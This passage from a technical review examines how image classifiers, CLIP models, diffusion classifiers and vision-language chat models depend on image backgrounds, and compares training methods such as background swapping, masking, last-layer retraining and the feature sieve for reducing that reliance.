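*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds noise only where a particular background feature appears. With noise over one such feature in pictures of loggerhead turtles, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%, and a CLIP transformer's fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. These results cover one feature of one class, so they don't show how common such strong dependence is.

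### The hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) separates the effect of pairing an object with a background from the difficulty of the objects and backgrounds themselves. Li tested 40 ordinary ImageNet classifiers of different designs, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Using everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, Li cut out eight kinds of object and pasted each onto eight kinds of background, with 100 images for every combination. The classifiers had to choose among the eight object labels.

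A pairing gives each kind of object a different kind of background, such as trucks on sea and cats on grass. There are 40,320 possible pairings. Li split the classifiers into two halves of similar ImageNet accuracy and used one half to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy. The other half then classified images from that pairing and from 200 random ones. Every pairing uses the same objects and backgrounds, so a few blurred objects or confusing backgrounds can't explain why one pairing is harder than the others.

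Pasting could cause errors by itself, so Li also pasted each object back onto its own scene. Li kept a classifier in the test only if this changed its number of correct answers by at most 8 out of 800. Of the 20 classifiers in the second half, 14 passed this check on new photographs that had not been used to choose the pairing.

Those 14 averaged 50.3% on the random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. The 6.6-point drop has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 8.8 points, and the drop on a third set of photographs was 7.1 points. The drop on the photographs used to choose the pairing was 7.4 points, but this is weaker evidence than the results from the new photographs, because the hardest of 40,320 pairings will look hard partly by chance. After allowing for the search, Li could be confident only of a drop of at least 1.3 points on the original photographs.

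The table divides the 6.6-point drop by object.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Drop from random pairings, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Building | 22.9 |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 |

Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on sea contribute about 4.6 of the 6.6 points. When Li left out aeroplanes, trucks, buildings and sea, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. Li had decided in advance to require a lower bound above 3 points, so this result did not meet the standard. The study is strong evidence that some combinations are hard for many classifiers, but much weaker evidence that classifiers depend on backgrounds in general.

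Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy had larger drops. The 15 classifiers in the second half trained only on standard ImageNet lost an average of 7.2 points, measured against all 64 combinations, and the five with extra training data lost 4.6. Extra data may help, but the group of five is small and may differ from the rest in other ways.

### CLIP and animals in unusual places

CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can classify an image by finding the label that matches it best. OpenAI trained its version on 400 million captioned images. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds dataset, this version correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water but 70.1% of those over land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water.

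Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested for the same weakness in real photographs. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains 45 kinds of animal, each photographed against common and uncommon backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the dataset, gives the example of polar bears on grass. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that CLIP models with various designs and training sets did worse on the uncommon backgrounds, while the change had little effect on ImageNet classifiers. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

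These results reversed the usual view that CLIP depends less on misleading features than ImageNet classifiers do. But the choice of images affects the ranking. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that earlier tests mostly used images chosen for the failures of ImageNet classifiers, which makes CLIP look better. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, raise a similar objection to CounterAnimal, which sorts its images by CLIP's accuracy. A test built around the mistakes of one kind of model will usually be easier for another kind, so neither sort of test can show which kind depends more on backgrounds.

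Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether backgrounds caused the errors. They divided each image into groups of similar patches, hid one group at a time from the model, and measured how much the image's match with the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most were mainly in the background. The CLIP model they tested misclassified 32.1% of the easier CounterAnimal images and 46.6% of the harder ones. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven, or 2.0% of all the easier images and 3.4% of all the harder ones. Background-driven errors would therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point rise in the error rate.

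Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. But this method could miss some effects of the background, because a grassy scene might change CLIP's answer from "jaguar" to "cheetah" even though most of the evidence for either label came from the cat. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion, that reliance on backgrounds cannot alone explain the CounterAnimal gaps in the models it covers.

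### Object size, patch size and training data

For a more controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background, from beaches to kitchens. The same CLIP model was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

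They then tested 18 CLIP-style models on these images and on versions with the objects at other sizes. The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that were background-driven. The number in each model's name is the width, in pixels, of the patches the model divides an image into.

| Model | Training data | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, object resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 14.0% | 38.2% |
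| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 14.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION | 17.8% | 32.7% |

In all 18 models, background-driven errors made up a larger share of the errors on resized objects, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the objects' smaller size. This agrees with Fatima and colleagues' results for resized ImageNet objects. The same caution applies here, because a smaller object also shows less detail.

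Smaller patches seem to help with resized objects. With DataComp, a filtered collection of captioned images, moving from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches reduced the share from 50.7% to 30.5%. Moayeri and colleagues also found that transformers were relatively more sensitive to backgrounds when their patches were larger. A small bird may fill only a few large patches, most of which will also contain some scenery.

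The evidence is weaker for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that carefully filtered training data reduces dependence on backgrounds. ViT-B/32 had a larger share of background-driven errors when trained on DataComp than on OpenAI's data, and ViT-L/14 had almost the same share with both.

They also conclude that size alone does not remove the dependence, since the very large ViT-bigG was only slightly better than ViT-L trained on the same data. These figures are shares of errors, however, and larger models usually make fewer errors overall. In *From What to How* (2025), by contrast, larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling images of a class from images that merely contained something associated with it.

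### Three ways of learning from captions

The training objective could also affect how much a model depends on backgrounds. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) compared three objectives using the same network design and about 92 million captioned images. InfoNCE, the objective behind CLIP, teaches a network to pick out the right caption from a batch. SigLIP treats each pairing of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question. LeVLJEPA, their own method, predicts the network's representation of the caption from the image, and of the image from the caption, without using mismatched pairs.

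They froze the trained networks, fitted a linear classifier to the original ImageNet-9 images, and tested it on the two mixed versions.

| Objective | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

Kuhn and colleagues found that LeVLJEPA had the smallest drop in accuracy from the original images to Mixed-Rand, at 17.2 points. Part of that drop comes from damage done by the pasting. SigLIP did slightly better than LeVLJEPA on Xiao and colleagues' gap, which largely cancels such damage. The difference of 0.2 points is about eight of the 4,050 test images, so it is weak evidence about which objective is better. LeVLJEPA was the most accurate on all three versions, but its advantage was not specific to wrong backgrounds.

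All three gaps are wider than the 6-point gap for Xiao and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50. Part of each gap may come from the linear classifier, which was trained on images whose backgrounds matched their classes, so the backgrounds helped predict the class. Even so, pretraining on tens of millions of images did not prevent the models from depending on backgrounds.

### When every pixel counts towards the score

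In a diffusion classifier, the size of the background can affect the answer directly through the scoring rule. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images with the help of a caption. To classify an image, researchers add noise to it and have the model predict that noise once for each candidate caption. They then choose the caption with the smallest total error:

error(caption) = Σ (actual noise − predicted noise)², summed over all positions

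Suppose the object covers 10,000 positions and the background 40,000. Compared with a wrong caption, the right one lowers the error by 3 units at each position on the object but raises it by 1 unit at each position in the background. This lowers the error by 30,000 units on the object and raises it by 40,000 in the background. The right caption's total error is therefore 10,000 units higher, so the classifier chooses the wrong label.

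*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on 20 ImageNet classes. Both models use the same text encoder.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

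Conflicting backgrounds lower the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 points. Fathi and colleagues report that OpenCLIP loses about 2 points, but their own figures show drops of 5.5 and 7.4. The diffusion classifier clearly depends more on backgrounds than OpenCLIP does, but the difference is smaller than they suggest.

They attribute the result to the sum over positions, and support this with maps in which more of the error lies in the background than on the object. The maps alone can't prove this explanation, because any error that is the same for every caption cancels when the classifier compares captions. A large background affects the classification only if changing the caption changes the model's predictions there.

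Another of their tests gives better support. They showed each classifier an image of several objects and two captions, one of which misnamed an object. When the misnamed object was the largest, the diffusion classifier chose the right caption 95.3% of the time. When it was a smaller one, accuracy fell to 58.5%, compared with 76.8% for OpenCLIP. Averaging the error separately over the object and the background, and weighting the two averages equally, would show how much of the dependence on backgrounds comes from area alone.

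### Chat models that accept images

Many chat models use an encoder like CLIP to process a picture and a language model to write the answer. Their dependence on backgrounds varies. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy in naming objects from 62% to 71%, which suggests that the background had been a distraction. For InternVL, another model of this kind, the background helped.

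Other tests found errors when the object and its surroundings didn't match. *ORIC* (2025) tests models on objects in unexpected settings and reports that the leading models of the time still struggled, although further training on similar questions helped. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes models that confused an object's colour with the background colour. These tests predate the strongest chat models of late 2026, so they don't show how much those models depend on backgrounds.

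### Predictive, available or both?

Changing a background after training can show that a model relies on it, but not why it learned to. The background may have been easy to extract, predictive of the label, or both.

Backgrounds predict labels in ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on images with the objects removed, and they still classified 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% by guessing. Even a statistically optimal classifier would use the background when it could not identify the object. Suppose the object is too small or blurred to recognise in 15% of images, and the background gives the right answer in half of those. Randomising the backgrounds would then lower the optimal classifier's accuracy by about 6 points, the same as the pretrained ResNet-50's gap, even though the optimal classifier has no shortcut bias. Nobody knows what the optimal classifier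 would score on ImageNet-9, so we cannot tell how much of the ResNet-50's gap comes from excessive reliance on backgrounds.

Xiao and colleagues left two explanations open. Networks may need background information to reach their usual accuracy, or training may bias them towards backgrounds whether or not they need that information.

Li's results show how hard it is to infer why even one combination of object and background is difficult to classify. If rare combinations were always the hardest, aeroplanes on buildings should have been much easier than trucks on sea, because buildings appear in 37% of COCO's aeroplane images and the sea in only 2% of its truck images. But the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where the frequencies may not match COCO's. The COCO figure for buildings also includes images with a terminal beside the runway, even when the aeroplane itself is against the sky. Predictivity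 also depends on whether a building points more strongly to another label, such as "bus".

Clutter may also contribute, since the edges of windows and walls could hide an aeroplane's outline. In the half of the classifiers used to choose the pairing, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower on buildings than on plain grey. But clutter is unlikely to explain everything, because snow is often about as plain as cloud, yet snow lowered accuracy by 30 points and cloud by only 4.

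The wrong answers could help to separate these explanations. If classifiers mostly labelled the aeroplanes on buildings "bus", they were probably using the buildings as a cue. If the errors were spread across many labels, clutter would be the more likely cause. But classifiers could use buildings as a cue for "bus" because buses often appear near buildings, because networks extract buildings easily, or both. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train models on images in which they separately control how often each background matches the label and how easy the background is to extract.

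## Which training methods make a network use the object?

Background swapping, masking and last-layer retraining have each raised accuracy above 90% on the Waterbirds group with the lowest accuracy. Swapping backgrounds during training makes the background less predictive. Masking keeps the background from reaching the classifier, and last-layer retraining changes only how much weight the classifier gives each learned feature. Because the methods work differently, the success or failure of each is evidence about why networks rely on backgrounds.

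### Swapping the backgrounds

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* describes a method called AutoBackSwap. People first mark which patches contain the bird in 287 training images. A network learns from these marks to find the bird in every other training image, and a second network fills in the background where the bird was. The classifier then trains on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, half from waterbird images and half from landbird images.

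The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four Waterbirds groups for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The last column shows the results of training without the 240 images in which bird and background are mismatched. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

| Training method | All training images | No mismatched images |
|---|---|---|
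| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary training with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier swapping method that needs exact bird outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | above 92.7% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining depend on mismatched images, so they fail without them. AutoBackSwap makes its own.

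The swapped backgrounds keep their size, colours and detail, so they should be about as easy to extract as before. Only their predictivity changes, falling to about 0.5. The result shows that networks can learn to ignore an available feature when it doesn't predict the label. This is consistent with both the availability hypothesis and the simpler view that only predictivity matters.

Errors in the bird masks are more informative about availability. In one test, the researchers marked a patch as bird if it contained at least one pixel of the bird, so each cut-out included more of the original background. Without mismatched images, this fringe of water or forest predicts the label perfectly, yet accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly. Such a small drop is consistent with the hypothesis because the fringe is a small feature, but ImageNet pretraining had also made the birds easy to recognise.

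How much AutoBackSwap helps depends on the data. On an artificial set of vehicle images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the easiest version of a dog-breed test, it scored 88.9%, about the same as ordinary training.

### Masking before or after the features mix

Each layer of a vision transformer mixes information between image patches, so by the last layer the activity at the bird's position may also carry information about the lake. Late masking discards the background positions only after the last layer, while early masking removes the background patches before the classifier processes them.

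*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compares early and late masking. When classifying 200 bird species against changed backgrounds, a model with accurate bird masks was right 88.8% of the time with early masking and 74.8% with late masking. On the worst group in ordinary Waterbirds, the figures were 97.2% and 84.0%. The late-masked models had evidently used information about the scenery that had spread to the bird's positions before the mask was applied.

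One method trains two transformers together and does not need ready-made masks. The first transformer divides the whole image into background and a chosen number of object parts. It learns to do this from the class labels and from rules that favour coherent parts. The second classifies the image using only the patches in those parts. It adds minus infinity to the attention score of every other patch, which makes that patch's influence exactly zero.

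The table compares this model on ImageNet-9 with DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on images without labels.

| Model | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 98.1% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 98.3% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| Two-stage model, base size | 97.5% | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

The gap is smaller than the base-size DINOv2's entirely because accuracy on random backgrounds is higher. About two thirds of the improvement over the large DINOv2 comes from lower accuracy on Mixed-Same. A gap of 2.4 points remains, possibly because the first transformer still processes the background, which can affect the patches it selects.

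In tests by Aniraj and colleagues, the timing of the masking mattered much more than removing the background completely, although they conclude that complete removal is necessary. On the 200-species task, their full two-stage model scored 86.1%. Soft masks, which let a little of the background through, lowered this to 85.7%, while leaving out the second transformer lowered it to 76.0%. Pretraining accounts for much of the success on ordinary Waterbirds, where DINOv2 scored 95.8% on the worst group without any masking, compared with 97.0% for the two-stage model.

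Because the first transformer learns partly from the labels, it can treat a shortcut as part of the object. In a test where most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, a model with eight parts used one for indoor furnishings. Removing that part after training raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%.

Masking hides the background from the classifier without changing the link between background and label. But it also removes the information in the background, as heavy blurring can. So its success confirms that backgrounds cause errors, but not that networks use them because they are easy to extract.

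### Retraining only the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the final layer on images balanced across the groups, so the network's features did not change. Yet worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% for hair colour in CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 95.3% to 91.3%, because the refitted layer gives up a cue that usually helps.

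A new final layer could not have achieved this unless the earlier layers had kept the information about the bird. The network had learned the core feature but given it too little weight. This also explains the 15.1% in the AutoBackSwap comparison. Even a network trained without mismatched images can recognise most birds against plain grey, but refitting its final layer on matched images does not favour the bird over the background, because both predict the label in those images.

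Kirichenko and colleagues found that training can suppress a hard feature, making it more difficult to decode. They used images with a zero or a one in the top half and a harder core feature in the bottom half, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label in training, a ResNet-20 got every image wrong in at least one group where the two did not match. A new final layer could still use the bottom half if it showed a digit or clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, the new layer could use the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

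The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. A network may fail to learn a hard feature when a much easier one predicts every label, but a few exceptions can be enough for it to learn both.

The final layer also explains only part of the preference for texture. Refitting it on images with altered textures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested refitting the final layer on medical images and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to misleading features.

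For the availability hypothesis, this means that an easy feature can gain its advantage either by keeping a harder feature from developing or by outweighing one that the network has already learned.

### Removing the easy feature from the early layers

If a network has suppressed a feature, its earlier layers have to change before it can use that feature. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's activity. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it until the auxiliary network gives every label the same probability. This erases the features that made the label easy to predict at that depth, so the main network has to use others.

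The sieve acts on availability more directly than the other methods because it targets features that can be decoded from a network's early layers. In MNIST-CIFAR, where ordinary networks don't use the photographs, the photograph could be partly decoded from a ResNet-50's early layers but not from its later ones. The sieve made the digit harder to decode and the photograph easier.

The effect on the network's answers was smaller. Tiwari and Shenoy chose the sieve's settings using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. When they randomised the digits, the resulting network was 62.4% accurate, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. When they randomised the photographs instead, accuracy was 48.9%. Erasing the easy feature had therefore stopped the network from relying on the digit, as the hypothesis predicts, but had not made the photographs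 easy to learn. The sieve worked much better on coloured digits, where it raised accuracy with random colours from 57.0% to 99.5%.

They also tested the sieve on photographs of activities in unusual places, such as climbing on ice when the training images showed climbing on rock. The sieve's accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 35.3% for the ordinary network they cite. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the sieve started from ImageNet weights. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 62.0% on the same task for ordinary classifiers on top of a pretrained ResNet-50.

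### Training models to differ

Teney and colleagues train many classifiers at once and penalise them for responding to the same features. For each pair of classifiers, the penalty is

∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

where h is the input and ∇g lists how much a classifier's top score would change with a slight change to each input value. The product is large when both classifiers are sensitive to the same values in the same direction.

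The test used images made of four blocks, each of which predicted the label. The table shows the best accuracy in a set of 32 models when only one block was informative. The top row is for networks trained with only that block informative.

| | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on this block alone | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
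| Models trained to differ | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the handwritten digit, despite their different starting weights. The digit was the easiest block without competition (top row) and the only one from which this small network could predict the label almost perfectly, so relying on it was reasonable. The penalty shows that the same network could have learned to use the other blocks.

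Yunis trains networks one after another instead. After each round, he finds the three input directions to which each weight matrix responds most strongly. He then restarts from new weights and bars the next network from using those directions:

∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

The columns of V are all the directions collected so far, and the multiplication removes them from the gradient. He removes them from the weights in the same way.

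On MNIST-CIFAR, the first networks relied entirely on the digits. Later ones used increasingly fine details of the digits and then began to use the photographs. Eventually, swapping the car and truck photographs produced an error rate above 70%. The labels and images were the same in every round, so the photographs had been usable from the start. The method therefore recovers a neglected feature, but the later networks also made more errors on ordinary test images.

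Barring directions helped little when Yunis trained sets of larger networks on ImageNet and tested their features on a different classification task. Accuracy was 30.4% with barred directions and 29.8% without. He suggests that the larger networks re-encoded the same features in new directions. Penalising similar internal activity instead of barring directions raised accuracy to 35.7%, but the test did not measure reliance on backgrounds.

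### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

A network that stops using the background may rely on another shortcut instead of the object. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to test this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as vans. Each vehicle appears on an urban or country background with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the second object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

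The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both cues pointed to the wrong label.

| Training method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
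| Last-layer retraining, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, both kinds of label | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When group DRO reduced reliance on the background, the network relied more than twice as much on the accompanying object, such as a cow, and the reverse was also true. Correcting for the background leaves the cow as predictive as before. The availability hypothesis would explain the switch if recognising a cow is easier than telling a van from a hatchback, but the study did not measure how easily a network learns each feature on its own.

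When both cues were wrong, last-layer retraining still lost 45.2 points, even with labels for both cues. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, lost only 16.4. This is further evidence that the features from ordinary training are not always good enough.

Methods that use an early version of the network to guess which images are mismatched have a related problem, because their effect depends on how early that version is. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the accompanying object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Methods that guessed after one pass reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the accompanying object, while those that guessed after two did the opposite.

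General-purpose augmentation can also make a network rely more on the background. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, increased the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong background from 15.3 to 45.0 points. It was also part of the heavy augmentation that did badly on Waterbirds. This may be because the rectangle can hide the parts that identify a vehicle or bird, while any visible corner of the scene still shows the kind of place.

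Li and colleagues report the same trade-off in ImageNet, where many training images of cardboard boxes carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Their evidence for a trade-off is weaker than in UrbanCars. The watermark raised accuracy on boxes by 30 points without training on altered backgrounds and by 36 points with it, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Across all classes, this training slightly reduced the harm from the watermark.

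Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut, using images in which that shortcut has been altered. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a test image resembles and weights the final layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.1 points for a wrong background, 2.7 for a wrong co-occurring object and 5.9 for both. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) also targets several shortcuts at once. It first trains a network to expose them, then makes the network less sensitive to them.

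### What each method needs to know

All these methods need some information beyond the labels, although some need it only after training.

| Method | What someone must know or provide |
|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap | That the background is misleading, and rough object masks for a few hundred images |
| Two-stage masking | That the label depends on an object, and a suitable number of parts |
| Last-layer retraining | A set of images balanced across every combination of label and shortcut |
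| Feature sieve | Validation images that reward the intended feature |
| Models trained to differ | A way to choose the right model afterwards |
| Barred directions | A way to tell which round uses the intended feature |
| Last Layer Ensemble | Every type of shortcut, and a way to alter each one |

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) argues that labelling shortcuts in advance, as group DRO and last-layer retraining require, is impractical. The sieve needs no such labels, and Tiwari and Shenoy report gains even when the validation images had the same misleading backgrounds as the training images. But this works only if using the object also improves accuracy on those validation images. If the background predicts every label in them, validation accuracy cannot show that the network is ignoring the object.

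Teney and colleagues explain why no training method can remove this requirement entirely. If every training photograph of climbing shows rock, the same images and labels could be meant for recognising activities or for recognising places. A method that always favoured the harder feature would succeed at one task and fail at the other.
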